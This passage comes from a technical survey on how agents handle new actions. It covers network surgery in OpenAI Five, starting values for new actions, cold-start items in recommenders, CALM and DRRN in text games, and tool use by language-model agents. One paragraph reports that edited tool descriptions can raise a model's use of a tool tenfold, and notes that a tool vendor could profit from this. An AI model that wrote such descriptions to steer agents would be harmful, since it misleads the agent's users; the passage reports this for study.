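In principle, the larger set should never be worse, because the agent can always fall back on the coarse actions. But this is guaranteed only for the best possible policy, and a trained policy can do worse, as in the slight decline with eight groups.

This approach works only if designers know a suitable parent for each new action. Half force has an obvious parent, but a blowtorch in a kitchen does not. Earlier versions also needed one output per action, so they could add finer steps but never cover a continuous range. *Learning in complex action spaces without policy gradients* (2024) describes a method that can cover one. In a preliminary experiment, its agents began with only full force in either direction or no force, and later switched to the whole range.

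### Extending a network without changing its behaviour

Over ten months, the developers of OpenAI Five made more than twenty successful changes to the game, the inputs, the actions or the network. They could not plan all of these in advance, and restarting training each time would have been too expensive, so they used "surgery" to carry the trained network over to the new version. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* states that immediately after a change, the new network should play exactly as the old one did.

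Developers can add units to a hidden layer without changing the action scores. Suppose an action's score is 1 times the output of one unit plus 0.5 times the output of another. If the outputs are 3 and 1, the score is 3.5. The developers add a third unit with random incoming weights and an outgoing weight of zero. Whatever the third unit outputs, the score is still 3.5. Training can then move the outgoing weight away from zero if the unit is useful. If the incoming weights were zero too, the unit would always output zero and neither set of weights would receive a gradient.

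The trick failed when the developers doubled the size of the network's memory, because the memory units feed back into each other, so they instead used small random weights, at the largest scale that did not noticeably reduce the agent's skill. After each surgery, the developers set the learning rate to zero for several hours so that the optimizer's running averages could adjust before the weights began to change.

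A new action in a softmax can't leave behaviour exactly unchanged, because any finite score takes some probability from the old actions. But designers can choose how much. To give a new action the probability p in a particular state, they need a starting score of

log( p / (1 − p) ) + log Σ_b exp(z_b),

where the sum covers the old actions. For the kitchen robot with scores of 3.0, −1.0 and 0.1, a probability of 1 percent requires a score of about −1.5. For the robot that behaves identically but has scores lower by 10, it requires −11.5. A single constant can be right only on average, since the sum varies between states.

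A rare new action can still disrupt a strategy if the agent uses it badly at important moments, so the developers introduced Buyback in a gradually growing share of games. If the agent's skill dropped, they went back and tried again more slowly.

Surgery saved time but may have weakened the final agent. After the project, the developers trained a new agent from scratch with the final game rules and network. Training took two months and about a fifth of the original run's computation, and the new agent won more than 98 percent of its games against the final OpenAI Five. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of surgery, because the original run also included many experiments with training settings. The developers estimate that restarting after every major change would have taken 40 months, though they would probably have made fewer changes.

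### Where the new action starts

The simplest starting value for a new action is zero. In *Adapting the Behavior of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Changing Action Spaces*, de la Rosa, Dusparic and Cardozo (2026) add a row of zeros to the agent's value table for each new action. The agent then goes back to choosing actions at random before gradually relying on its values again. In a 9-by-9 grid with a reward of 100 at the goal, they added a "jump" action after 300 episodes. The agent learned to jump to the goal by a shorter route, while an ordinary Q-learning agent, which by then rarely explored, kept to its old route.

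Starting a new action's value at zero affects whether the agent tries it. If the goal is five moves away and gamma is 0.9, the best old action is worth about 66, so an agent that always picks the highest-valued action will not try the new one. If each move has a reward of -1 and the goal has no reward, all the old values are negative, and the agent will immediately try the new action in every state it reaches.

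Suppose the knife is worth 6, a new peeler is worth 8, and each try moves the peeler's estimated value a tenth of the way to its true value. If the estimate starts at 0, it takes 14 tries to overtake the knife's value. If the robot explores on 5 percent of its steps and picks among four tools at random, that takes about 1,100 visits to the same state. If the peeler inherits the knife's value of 6, a single try raises its estimate to 6.2 and the robot switches. If the peeler is actually worth only 1, one try lowers the inherited estimate to 5.5 and the robot goes back to the knife. Inheriting a value from a similar action therefore makes sense when one bad try does little harm.

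Random weights carry no information about the new action, but AACL replaces them with fitted ones during its exploration phase. Chandak and colleagues' method also fits the new rows before the policy relies on them, essentially basing a new action's score on the scores of actions with similar effects. Designers don't have to name a parent action, but the agent has to spend some time acting at random. Chandak and colleagues also assume that rewards depend only on the state, which excludes tools with the same effect but different running costs. In a real kitchen, the more expensive of two such tools could start with too high a score.

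A description can also supply the starting score, as *Expanding the Action Space of LLMs to Reason Beyond Language* proposes for language models. If the description is a single word, such as "calculate", the new action gets a copy of that word's output weights. The researchers found that the model might still not get enough practice with the action, so during training they force it at points where the model was likely to write the word and compare the result with that of the unforced attempt. They use this comparison only when all the ordinary attempts at a problem have failed.

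No study has compared these starting values on a common task. The closest evidence comes from two comparisons within single projects, one involving the StarCraft variant without the parent's value and the other involving Chandak and colleagues' agent with extra outputs but no refitting. In both, the agent that used information from related actions did much better, and the new actions were closely related to the old ones.

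## New items in recommender systems

Each item a recommender system can show is an action, and new actions arrive every day. People upload more than 500 hours of video to YouTube every minute (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2023, *Fresh Content Needs More Attention*). The state is what the system knows about the user, and the reward might be 1 for a click and 0 otherwise. *Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Recommendations* (Theocharous, Chandak and colleagues, 2020) treats all of a user's visits as one episode, but notes that most systems consider only the response to the current recommendation. Researchers call this simpler problem a contextual bandit.

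A new film has no clicks for a recommender system to learn from. This is called the cold-start problem, but many papers also use that name for the problem of a new user. Nguyen, Mary and Preux (2014) define the two separately in *Cold-start Problems in Recommendation Systems via Contextual-bandit Algorithms*. In reinforcement-learning terms, a new user is an unfamiliar state and a new film is an unfamiliar action. The system can ask a new user which films they like. It can't question a film this way, as Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2018) point out in *Addressing the Item Cold-start Problem by Attribute-driven Active Learning*, so it has to find people willing to watch it.

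### How a new item stays hidden

Many recommenders identify each item only by an arbitrary number. Each number has its own embedding, which starts at random values and changes only when users respond to the item. Suppose a user's embedding is (3, 1) and the score is the dot product of the user's and item's embeddings. A popular film with the learned embedding (0.8, 0.5) gets a score of 2.9. A new film that starts at (0.02, −0.05) gets 0.01, whatever the film is about.

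If a recommender system shows a user only the ten films with the highest scores, and a new film isn't among them, the user won't see it. If the same thing happens with other users, the film gets no clicks, its embedding stays where it started, and the system keeps leaving it out. *Long-Term Value of Exploration* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes this feedback loop at Google.

Systems that also use descriptions of items can still underrate new ones. Gudmundsson, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *PinEqualizer*, found this at Pinterest, whose ranking models relied heavily on how often users had engaged with an item. They now randomly blank out these engagement figures during training so that the models rely more on content. Blanking out each figure independently worked better than blanking them all out together.

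### Features and an optimistic bonus

Li, Chu and colleagues (2010), in *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation*, developed a method called LinUCB to choose articles for Yahoo's front page. It adds a bonus for uncertainty to each article's estimated click rate:

score = x · θ + α √( xᵀ A⁻¹ x ), where A = I + Σ x_i x_iᵀ.

Here x is a list of features, θ contains the weights learned from clicks, and α sets the size of the bonus. The sum covers the features of every earlier showing. The identity matrix I is a regularizer that keeps the uncertainty finite before there are any data.

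Suppose politics articles have the features (1, 0), sports articles have (0, 1), and all articles share one matrix A. After the system has shown politics articles 99 times and sports articles never, A has 100 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The square root is then √(1/100) = 0.1 for a politics article and √(1/1) = 1 for a new sports article.

If users clicked on 10 of the 99 politics articles, the estimated click rate is 10/100 = 0.10. With α = 0.5, adding the uncertainty bonus gives politics a score of 0.10 + 0.05 = 0.15 and sports a score of 0 + 0.5 = 0.5, so the system shows the sports article. If nobody clicks on it, its score falls below 0.15 after 11 showings and the system returns to politics. Pessimistic value learning would subtract the uncertainty instead, so the system would never show the sports article. Nguyen and colleagues warn that the bonus needs careful tuning,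 because the system shows too many unsuitable new items if the bonus is large and none if it is small.

With a shared matrix, a new item gets a large bonus only if its features are unfamiliar. A politics article published a minute ago also has the features (1, 0), so its uncertainty is only 0.1 even though nobody has seen it. Zhu and colleagues illustrate how this can go wrong with the film *Taken 3*, which shares its genres, screenwriters and many of its actors with *Taken* but has an average rating of 6.3, compared with 8.0 for the original. A system that relied on these features would predict a rating that was much too high, with little uncertainty. Zhu and colleagues instead choose a small group of users to rate each new film first, selecting people who are likely to rate it, whose predicted ratings differ, and whose past ratings were close to the average.

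The basic version of LinUCB avoids the problem by keeping a separate matrix and weights for each article. Every new article then starts with an estimate of zero and a large bonus, but clicks on one article provide no information about another. A hybrid version combines these separate weights with weights shared across articles.

Li and colleagues tested both versions on about 36 million recorded visits in which Yahoo had chosen articles at random. They counted only the visits where the algorithm chose the article Yahoo had shown. The table gives click rates relative to random choice. In the last column, the algorithms could learn from only 1 percent of the data, which simulates a large catalogue where each article is shown only a few times.

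| | All data | 1 percent of data |
|---|---|---|
| Occasional random choices, no features | 1.60 | 1.23 |
| Occasional random choices, hybrid weights | 1.74 | 1.34 |
| LinUCB, separate weights | 1.80 | 1.38 |
| LinUCB, hybrid weights | 1.73 | 1.48 |

When data were plentiful, the hybrid model did equally well with the bonus and with occasional random choices, so nearly all of the improvement came from the features. The bonus made a clear difference when data were scarce, as they are for a new item.

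Gudmundsson and colleagues use two kinds of bonus at Pinterest. The simpler one is

α / √(1 + β × number of showings),

which gives every new item the same bonus whatever its features. The other applies the LinUCB formula to the features in the ranking network's last hidden layer, with one matrix for all items. The simple rule would give *Taken 3* a full bonus, while the other might give it almost none. On one part of the site, the simple rule raised engagement with little-shown items by 3.1 percent, and the network-based bonus added another 5.3 percent.

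### Predicting an embedding from content

A bonus gets a new item shown but doesn't improve the estimate of who will like it. The system can improve that estimate by computing the item's embedding from its content. Google's fresh-content recommender does this with a "two-tower" model, which has one network for the user's history and another for the item's features. The item network can process a new video as soon as someone uploads it. He and colleagues' text-game player has a similar two-network design.

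A system that already has a trained embedding for each item number can instead learn to predict what a new item's embedding would be after training. Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2023) developed such a method at Tencent News, described in *Item Cold Start Recommendation via Adversarial Variational Autoencoder Warm-up*. They train an autoencoder to compress and rebuild the embeddings of established items, and a second encoder to produce the same compressed version from an item's category and other information. For a new item, the second encoder and the decoder together produce a starting embedding. They also train a classifier to distinguish predicted embeddings from real ones, and training makes the predictions harder to detect.

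On a set of film ratings, Zhang and colleagues measured how often the system ranked a film a user liked above one the user didn't. After training on the first 20 ratings of each new film, the figure was 74.5 percent with random starting embeddings and 79.1 percent with predicted ones. After 60 ratings, the figures were 76.7 and 80.6 percent. An earlier method that also predicted embeddings from content, but without a classifier, reached 78.5 and 80.6 percent, so the classifier contributed little. On advertising data, where the first measurement came after 500 responses per item, the new method improved the result only from 61.3 to 61.9 percent.

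These figures show that a better start still helps after some ratings have arrived, but they don't measure how well the system ranks a film that nobody has rated. The classifier can't guarantee a good prediction either, since an embedding can look typical of films in general and still be wrong for a particular film.

### Codes built from shared parts

*Recommender Systems with Generative Retrieval* (Rajput, Mehta and colleagues, 2023) replaces item numbers with semantic IDs, which are short codes based on each item's content. Its system, TIGER, generates the code of the item it recommends piece by piece, much as a language model generates a long word. In principle, it can generate the code of an item that was not in its training data.

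TIGER creates a product's code by turning its title, price, brand and category into an embedding and compressing that to 32 numbers. It then finds the closest of 256 reference lists, subtracts it, and repeats this twice on what is left, using a new set of 256 lists each time. If the product were described by a single number, such as 6.3, the method might approximate it by 5, leaving 1.3, and then approximate 1.3 by 1, leaving 0.3. The code records which list was chosen at each step, so its first part describes the product roughly and the later parts add detail. Two similar shampoos might both get (7, 1, 4), so a fourth part distinguishes them as (7, 1, 4, 0) and (7, 1, 4, 1).

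A transformer reads the codes of the products a user has already chosen, h, and predicts the next code one part at a time:

P(item | h) = P(c₁ | h) × P(c₂ | h, c₁) × P(c₃ | h, c₁, c₂) × P(c₄ | h, c₁, c₂, c₃).

Rajput and colleagues tested TIGER on new items by removing 5 percent of the test products from the training data for beauty products. Whenever TIGER generated a code, the program also considered unseen products whose codes had the same first three parts, up to a fixed share of the list. When that share was at least 10 percent, this method found more of the right products than a search for the products with the most similar descriptions. But TIGER only had to generate the code of a similar product, and the program's rule then added the new one.

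In *Can Generative Recommendation Reach Cold Items?*, Peng, Tong and colleagues (2026) ran a more realistic test. They trained TIGER on interactions up to a certain date and tested it on later ones, so the new items were those that first appeared after that date. The table shows how often a list of 20 recommendations included at least one item the user went on to choose. The last three columns are for modified versions of TIGER.

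| | Familiar items | New items | New items, less order-dependent codes | New items, scoring candidates | New items, added context |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon beauty products | 1.33% | 0.02% | 0.05% | 0.83% | 0.04% |
| Amazon sports products | 1.41% | 0.02% | 0.11% | 1.39% | 0.08% |
| WeiboDaily | 75.9% | 0.31% | 0.75% | 0.75% | 1.13% |
| WeiboTech | 41.0% | 0.00% | 1.23% | 2.93% | 1.68% |

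The original TIGER almost never found new items. Twenty random recommendations from a catalogue of 20,000 products would include any given product 0.1 percent of the time, so TIGER may have done worse than chance on the Amazon data.

TIGER's training could explain this. Suppose a new shampoo gets the code (7, 1, 9), and the training data contain many products whose codes start with (7, 1) but none whose codes continue with 9. Training then lowers the probability of 9 after (7, 1), just as it lowers the probability of an action that is available but never tried while other actions do well.

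Peng and colleagues found that TIGER rarely retrieved new products, even when every part of their codes had appeared in training. About 40 percent of the new sports products had such codes, but TIGER retrieved only 0.006 percent of them. It retrieved 1 percent of the new products whose first three parts matched those of a training product, but only 0.2 percent of the new products had such a match. The rule that Rajput and colleagues used to add unseen products would therefore probably have helped little here.

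TIGER correctly predicted the first part of the code, which roughly indicates what a user wants, for 12 percent of new sports products and 18 percent of familiar ones. It was much less accurate at completing the codes of new items. Given the first two parts on WeiboDaily, it completed 75 percent of the familiar codes and 1.5 percent of the new ones.

The version that scores candidates keeps TIGER's network for reading the user's history but compares items instead of generating a code. It found the most new items on three of the four datasets, including some items whose codes contained unfamiliar parts, but its result for familiar items on WeiboDaily fell from 75.9 to 32.6 percent.

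Reinforcement learning can train these systems further. *From Interests to Semantic IDs* (2026) describes a method that keeps the existing codes and changes how training assigns credit for recommendations. As with other new actions, reinforcement learning can directly reward a new item only if the policy sometimes outputs that item's code.

Semantic IDs can also describe items in a system that scores them. *IDs That Mean Something* (2026) reports that this improved results for new items at Google, Kuaishou and Meta. Pinterest found the same. The network then only has to take a new code as input, not generate it.

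### Live tests of showing new items

Showing users an unfamiliar item makes recommendations worse in the short term but may improve them later. An ordinary experiment, which splits users into two groups, can't measure the effect on items, because if one group helps the system discover a good video, the system will then recommend it to the other group too.

Su and colleagues split both the users and the videos of a large short-video platform into groups. For example, one group of 5 percent of users saw only 5 percent of the videos, and a second group of the same size saw only a different 5 percent. One group used the normal system, while the other had slots reserved for new and little-watched videos. Once a video had received enough positive responses, it lost access to these slots and had to compete normally.

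The researchers then counted the videos that succeeded without further help. The reserved slots increased the number of videos with over 100 further positive responses within a week by 119 percent. Over three months, the number with more than 10 million positive responses rose by 54 percent. Part of the increase came from creators, who produced more successful videos when the system showed new ones to users.

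In a similar one-month experiment with a single reserved slot, Wang and colleagues found that total viewing time fell by 0.12 percent, while viewing time for small creators rose by 5.5 percent. Creators also uploaded more, and the increase grew during the experiment.

Su and colleagues tested whether users benefit from a larger choice of videos by hiding a random share of videos from some users for four weeks. The number of satisfied daily users fell, and the loss grew over time. This supports showing new items only indirectly, because hiding random videos may not have the same effect as failing to discover new ones.

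Another of their experiments tested the feedback loop more directly. They trained one model on data from a system that deliberately showed items it was uncertain about and another on data from the normal system, then used both in the same way, without deliberate exploration. Users were more satisfied with the first model, and its advantage grew over three months, so the data from showing uncertain items improved later recommendations.

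Pinterest uses a different design, partly because splitting the catalogue would give each group far fewer items. One group of users sees only items created before the experiment began. The other also sees new items, with an equal number of items removed at random. In 2025, access to new items increased shopping sessions by 18.5 percent, several times the gain for other sessions. Merchants add many products in bulk, and few users have saved them, so the system has little information about them at first.

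Gudmundsson and colleagues also tallied the gains from individual changes on one part of the site. Better features in the ranking model raised engagement with little-shown items by 18.5 percent, and a separate pool of promising new items raised it by 16.9 percent. Both gains were larger than those from the two bonuses. The changes came at different times and built on each other, so the figures are not a controlled comparison. They still suggest that designers should improve the features that describe a new item before relying on a bonus to get it shown.

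## Language models as a guide to actions in text games

A text game describes a scene, and the player replies by typing a command such as "open door". The game accepts only some commands and does not list them. Zork I recognizes 697 words, which allow about 236 billion four-word strings, and almost all of these are useless, such as "eat troll with egg". Every new game has its own objects and puzzles, so an agent trained on other games will need commands it has never typed. A person who knows English can still guess that moving a rug might be useful.

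### Scoring a command from its words

Some text games make choosing an action easier by offering a few written options at each step. Ji He and colleagues tested the deep reinforcement relevance network (DRRN), which uses one network to process the scene and another to process the options, on two such games. In the harder game, *Machine of Death*, which offers up to nine options at a time, DRRN earned an average reward of 11.2. The best network without this two-part design earned 5.2. People averaged −5.5 on their first attempts and 16.0 with experience.

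He and colleagues then had two people reword nearly all the options. About 19 percent of the words in the new versions were not in DRRN's vocabulary. Without further training, its reward fell only to 10.5. The other networks' rewards hardly changed either, so handling reworded options does not depend on the two-part design. This test is easier than adding a new action, because every reworded option had the same effect as the original.

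DRRN also assigned values to options that the game doesn't contain. In one scene, people on the street suddenly look up in terror and flee. For the game's own options, DRRN gave looking up a value of 16.6 and walking on regardless a value of −21.5. For the added options, it gave "Stay there" 2.8, "Insert a coin" −1.4 and "Yell at everyone" −13.5. The order seems sensible, but nobody can check the added options' values because the game never lets a player choose them.

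### Generating valid commands

DRRN can only score commands that someone supplies. Tao, Côté and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Solving Text-based Games by Producing Adaptive Action Spaces*, trained networks to generate the commands instead. They used TextWorld, a program that generates simple text games and can list the valid commands (those that change the game's state) in any situation. Each network took the description of the room and the player's possessions as input and generated every command it predicted to be valid.

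The best network found 95 percent of the valid commands in the test situations, and 98 percent of the commands it wrote were valid. It found 83 percent of the valid commands that had not appeared in training, while a network that wrote each command separately found only 12 percent. These unseen commands were probably new combinations of familiar words, since all the games drew on the same 887 words.

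Tao and colleagues warned that a fixed generator limits any agent that relies on it. If the generator never writes a command the game requires, the agent can't finish the game, however well it chooses among the commands the generator does write.

### How CALM proposes and ranks commands

Yao, Rao and colleagues (2020), in *Keep CALM and Explore*, combined a generator with DRRN. Their generator, CALM, learned from people. It started as GPT-2, a small language model from 2019 that had already trained on web text. The researchers trained it further on transcripts from a club whose members play text games together. The full collection covers 590 games and contains about 224,000 commands. In a new game, the system works as follows:

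1. CALM reads the current scene, the previous scene and the command between them.
2. It lists the 30 commands that a person would be most likely to type next.
3. A small classifier reads the game's replies and removes commands that the game has rejected.
4. DRRN estimates the value of each remaining command, and a softmax over these values picks one.
5. The game's rewards train DRRN with Q-learning. CALM's weights stay fixed, so that it doesn't adapt to one game and lose its general knowledge.

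CALM therefore uses its knowledge of commands zero-shot, but DRRN starts afresh in each game and practises for a million steps.

The researchers tested the system on 28 games from Jericho, a collection of text games written by people, and left all transcripts of these games out of CALM's training. On average, the system earned 9.4 percent of a game's maximum score. NAIL, a set of hand-written rules, was the best earlier player that worked without a list of valid commands, and it earned 5.6 percent. The relative gain is 69 percent, but the absolute gain is only 3.8 percentage points, and the new system scored zero in nine of the games.

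Jericho can also list the valid commands by trying combinations of verbs and objects and checking whether the game's state changes. DRRN earned 13.0 percent when it chose from this list, and another agent that used the list in training earned 10.8 percent. The system with CALM still beat both on eight games. Yao, Rao and colleagues suggest that the CALM system benefits from leaving out commands that are valid but pointless, such as "throw egg at sword".

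A later experiment weakens that explanation. In the game *Detective*, the system with CALM scored 290 and DRRN with the list scored 198. In *Inhumane*, they scored 25.7 and 0.7. But *Reading and Acting while Blindfolded* (Yao, Narasimhan and Hausknecht, 2021) reports that DRRN, when trained again with the list, scored 290 in *Detective* and 21.1 in *Inhumane*. Most of CALM's lead in these two games may therefore have come from differences in how the researchers trained DRRN.

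The table shows what happened when the researchers changed one part of the system. They ran most of these versions only once per game, so small differences mean little.

| Version of the system | Average share of maximum score |
|---|---|
| Standard, with 30 candidates | 9.4% |
| 10 candidates | 5.6% |
| 20 candidates | 9.6% |
| 40 candidates | 9.2% |
| One fifth of the transcripts | 8.1% |
| Half of the transcripts | 8.4% |
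| Transcripts of some test games added | 10.9% |
| No earlier training on web text | 6.8% |
| Counts of word pairs instead of GPT-2 | 5.5% |
| Random choice among CALM's candidates | 1.8% |

Training on web text and training on transcripts both mattered. Without any transcripts, GPT-2 wrote commands that the games couldn't parse. But a fifth of the transcripts gave most of the benefit, which suggests that GPT-2 mainly had to learn how players phrase commands. The extra transcripts of test games raised the average, but the largest gains were in other games, so memorized solutions don't explain the improvement.

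### What people type and what earns reward

A new command's chance of being chosen in this system depends on two separate numbers. One is the probability that a person would type it in context c, which CALM learned from other games. The other is its value Q, which DRRN learns from reward in the current game. Leaving aside the filter for rejected commands, the policy is

π(a | c) = exp Q(c, a) / Σ_b exp Q(c, b) if a is among CALM's 30 candidates, and 0 otherwise,

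where the sum covers the candidates. CALM therefore acts as a learned action mask. The command in 30th place competes on equal terms with the one in first place, while the command in 31st place has no chance, whatever reward it would bring.

A command that earns reward in a text game can be one that a person would see little reason to try. At one point in Zork I, the player is in a tree beside a jewelled egg. After training, DRRN gave "get egg" a value of 17.03, "take egg" 17.02, "eat egg" 16.99 and "down" 13.22, so it chose each of the three egg commands about a third of the time. In the recorded game it chose "eat egg" and earned 5 points, because the game has the player pick up the egg before it rejects the attempt to eat it.

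An agent can't learn from reward to use the right command if CALM never proposes it. In another scene from Zork I, the player must move a rug to uncover a trapdoor. CALM's 30 candidates included "get rug", "take rug" and "wear sword", but no command to push or move the rug. An agent may get a better list if it returns to the room after doing something else, because CALM's list depends on the previous command. But in *Pentari*, the system scored zero even with 40 candidates, most likely because a necessary command was missing. DRRN scored 27 in the same game with the list of valid commands.

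The system was also weak at ranking actions. During training, it often found high-scoring sequences that it later failed to repeat. If it had always repeated its best attempt, its average would have been 14.7 percent, higher than that of any agent in the comparison.

### Replacing words with meaningless codes

DRRN reads the words of each command, so what it learns about "take egg" could help it with "take lamp". Yao, Narasimhan and Hausknecht tested whether DRRN needs this ability by replacing each scene and each command with a list of random numbers. The same text always got the same list, but texts that differed by one word got unrelated lists, so a person could hardly play a game in this form.

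DRRN played slightly better with codes than with words. Across 12 Jericho games, its average score at the end of training was 25 percent of the maximum with codes and 21 percent with words. Zork I was the only game in which its final score was lower with codes (35.5 points) than with words (39.4). When the researchers added randomness to the games, both versions scored about 17 percent.

Recognizing the exact situation mattered much more. When DRRN could read the commands but saw only the name of the current location, its average fell to 12 percent. The agents seem to have memorized which command works in which situation, and they can do that as well with codes as with sentences. Memorizing was easy because the agents were trained and tested in the same game and always had the short list of valid commands.

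These results show that a good score in a familiar game is no evidence that the agent can judge an unfamiliar command. With codes, the agent's estimate of the value of a command it has never tried is arbitrary. But the results don't show that a network like DRRN can never use the meaning of words. A network that saw only codes would have failed on He and colleagues' reworded options, since each new wording would have had a new random code.

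The researchers also tested whether knowledge of words carries over to another game. They took the parts of DRRN that had learned to read text in Zork I, froze them and trained the rest of the network on Zork III, where the maximum score is 7. The frozen parts scored lower than random codes, which reached about 0.3. But a version that had also learned to identify which command caused each change in Zork I reached about 1 after 10,000 steps, while the best agent trained from scratch on Zork III reached only 0.4 after 100,000. The two games are closely related, which makes transfer easier, but the results suggest that reward alone taught DRRN little about words that was useful elsewhere.

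CALM itself can't work from codes, because it has to write commands. So it is quite possible that, in the combined system, knowledge of language determines which commands the agent considers, while the ranking of those commands relies mostly on memory.

### Training the language model with reward

Carta, Romac and colleagues (2023), in *Grounding Large Language Models in Interactive Environments with Online Reinforcement Learning*, gave both jobs to one network. Their agent must find and move objects in a room that it sees only as text, using six commands such as "turn left" and "pick up". A language model with 780 million weights, Flan-T5, reads the goal, the recent scenes and the list of commands. The score of a command made up of the words w₁, w₂ and so on is

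score(a) = Σ_j log P(w_j | prompt, earlier words of a),

and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Suppose the model gives "go" a probability of 0.5 and "forward" after it 0.9, for a product of 0.45. If "turn left" has a product of 0.15 and these are the only two commands, the agent goes forward 75 percent of the time. If someone adds "jump" with a probability of 0.02, the agent will jump 3 percent of the time. The new command needs no new weights, and its first score depends on how natural it sounds in context. Long commands tend to start at a disadvantage, because each additional word multiplies the product by a number no greater than 1. Similar questions arise for software tools that a language model knows only from a text description.

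Carta and colleagues used reward to update the language model's own weights, so the probability it gives a command reflects both what people would say and what has earned reward. This made learning fast. The model succeeded in 80 percent of episodes after 250,000 steps, while DRRN was still below 20 percent after 1.5 million. Adding useless commands such as "sleep" and "think" didn't slow learning, probably because the model gave them low probabilities from the start. When they replaced the word outputs with new numbered outputs, the same model needed about 250,000 steps to overtake networks that had never trained on language.

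They then froze the trained model and changed the words. The last two rows cover the simplest task, walking to an object, where choosing at random succeeds more often.

| Success rate | After training with reward | Before training with reward | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.89 | 0.11 | 0.15 |
| Unfamiliar nouns for objects | 0.87 | 0.09 | 0.15 |
| Invented names for objects | 0.88 | 0.11 | 0.15 |
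| Synonyms for commands | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.15 |
| French commands, English scenes | 0.15 | 0.26 | 0.30 |
| Everything in French | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.30 |

New names for objects made almost no difference, but with synonyms for commands, such as "move ahead" for "go forward", the model did only as well as random choice. Carta and colleagues conclude that learning a command also helps with its synonyms, because the model still did better than before training. This is doubtful because the model only matched random choice, and the result is uncertain by ±0.12. With French commands, training lowered the success rate from 0.26 to 0.15.

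The researchers think the model overfitted to the wording of the commands. One likely reason is that the objects changed from episode to episode while the six commands stayed the same, so the model could treat "go forward" as a fixed label. If so, varying the wording during training should help, much as training on random subsets of tools helped Jain and colleagues' policies.

In another test, Carta and colleagues swapped the effects of "turn left" and "turn right" and trained the model from the start. It did worse at first but soon learned about as fast as with the normal commands, so enough training can override a command's ordinary meaning. A frozen policy would keep turning the wrong way because it gets no further training.

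The experiments replaced all the commands at once. If designers instead added "move ahead" to a list that still contained "go forward", the trained model would probably keep using the old command. This would be harmless with a synonym, but the model could ignore a useful new command for the same reason.

### Results for newer models

Newer language models can play text games without training on the game's rewards. *TextQuests* (Phan, Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) tested them on 25 commercial games, mostly from the 1980s. The models wrote their own commands, kept the full history of the game in their input and could return to any earlier point. Their score was the share of a game's essential steps they completed within 500 commands. Each model played once without help and once with the game's official hint booklet, which contains often cryptic clues but no complete solution.

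| Average progress | Without hints | With hints |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 37.8% | 70.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 33.9% | 68.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 23.2% | 60.6% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 15.2% | 23.8% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 12.0% | 18.1% |

These figures aren't comparable with CALM's 9.4 percent, which measures points in a different set of games. The hints helped the strongest models most, adding 32 percentage points for GPT-5 but only 6 for GPT-OSS 120B. Phan and colleagues describe models that acted as if they had picked up objects when they hadn't, or that walked in circles. In one game, most models climbed a cliff and then couldn't get down, although they only had to reverse their earlier moves. These failures have little to do with phrasing commands.

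All the models in this table date from 2025, and later ones are much stronger. GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect scores on ARC-AGI-3, for example, show that a 2026 model can work out unfamiliar controls by trying them. Old text games test this ability less reliably because their solutions have been online for decades. *Playing With AI* (2026), which tested chat models on Zork I, acknowledges that the models' training data may include walkthroughs, so a model that types "move rug" may be remembering the answer.

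A game written from scratch reduces this risk, because its solution is much less likely to be in the training data than a walkthrough of Zork. The LessWrong post *claude opus 5 just beat my text based adventure game* describes a hobbyist's ten-room game, created in April, in which the player has to collect three keys. The hardest puzzle requires finding a missing crank handle and using it to turn a rotating room. Claude Opus 5 was the first model to finish the game, with the help of software that managed its play, but this is evidence from only one small game.

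Training on a particular game can still help. *Dual-Scale World Models for LLM Agents Towards Hard-Exploration Problems* (2025) compared language-model agents with reinforcement-learning and search methods on ten Jericho games. Its own agent, which received the list of valid commands, did better than the other language-model agents on seven games but was the best overall on only three. *PriorZero* (2026) alternates between training a language model and a world model on each game, using the world model's value estimates to improve the language model's choice of commands. On four Jericho games, the language model got better at playing on its own over successive rounds, though its performance often dipped at the start of a round.

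## New tools for language-model agents

Developers who give a language model software tools, such as a web search or a currency converter, usually put each tool's name and description into the model's input. The model therefore doesn't have to guess which tools exist, as a player of a text game has to guess commands. It calls a tool by writing the tool's name. Since no tool has weights of its own, adding one takes only a few lines of text, and the model can call it immediately.

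Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained agents of this kind to answer questions about places in Beijing. A question takes several steps:

1. The input lists every tool with its name, a sentence about what it does and the information it needs. One tool, "caller_id_lookup", needs a phone number and returns the name of the place.
2. The model reads the list and the question, then writes a tool's name and a phone number in a fixed format.
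3. A program recognizes the end of the call, runs the tool and adds the result to the input.
4. The model writes another call or a final answer.

As with commands in a text game, the probability of a tool call is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Adding a tool can also change how the model ranks the old ones. If a policy scores each action separately, a new action lowers the probabilities of the old ones but doesn't change their ranking. A language model's calls depend on all the tool descriptions together, so adding a description of a peeler could make it rank the spoon above the knife.

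### Rewording a description

Rewording a tool's description can make language models use the tool more often without making it more useful. *Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs are Unreliable* (2025) reports that some edits to a tool's description made GPT-4.1 and the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B use the tool up to ten times as often as with the original text.

An effect of this size can outweigh a large difference in value. If editing a tool's description raises the share of the time an agent chooses it from 5 to 50 percent, the edit has the same effect as adding 2.9 to the tool's score in a softmax, even though the tool works exactly as before. Anyone who writes a tool's description, including a company that earns money when agents use the tool, can therefore influence its initial score.

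The recordings that Jain, Szot and Lim used are harder to manipulate this way because they come from running the tool. The tenfold figure comes from testing only some of the possible edits, so others could have a larger effect. The tests were also mostly on models with fewer than 10 billion weights, so they are weak evidence of how easily the strongest current models are swayed.

### When names and descriptions disagree

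Lv and colleagues tested whether trained agents rely on a tool's name or its description. They started with Qwen2.5-7B and gave it 12 tools that look up places, phone numbers, distances and ticket prices. The places had random strings for names, so the model could not answer from memory. They used 6,050 training questions and 880 test questions, which needed up to six calls each.

The researchers trained one copy of the model to imitate example solutions and another with GRPO, a policy-gradient method in which the model attempts each question several times and training reinforces the attempts that score above the group's average. A correct answer earned 0.8 points and the correct format earned 0.2.

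They then changed the tools without further training. In most tests, they changed one tool at a time and repeated the test for three tools. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, averaged across tools when a test covered several.

| | Untrained | Imitation | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original tools | 29.3 | 82.3 | 91.4 |
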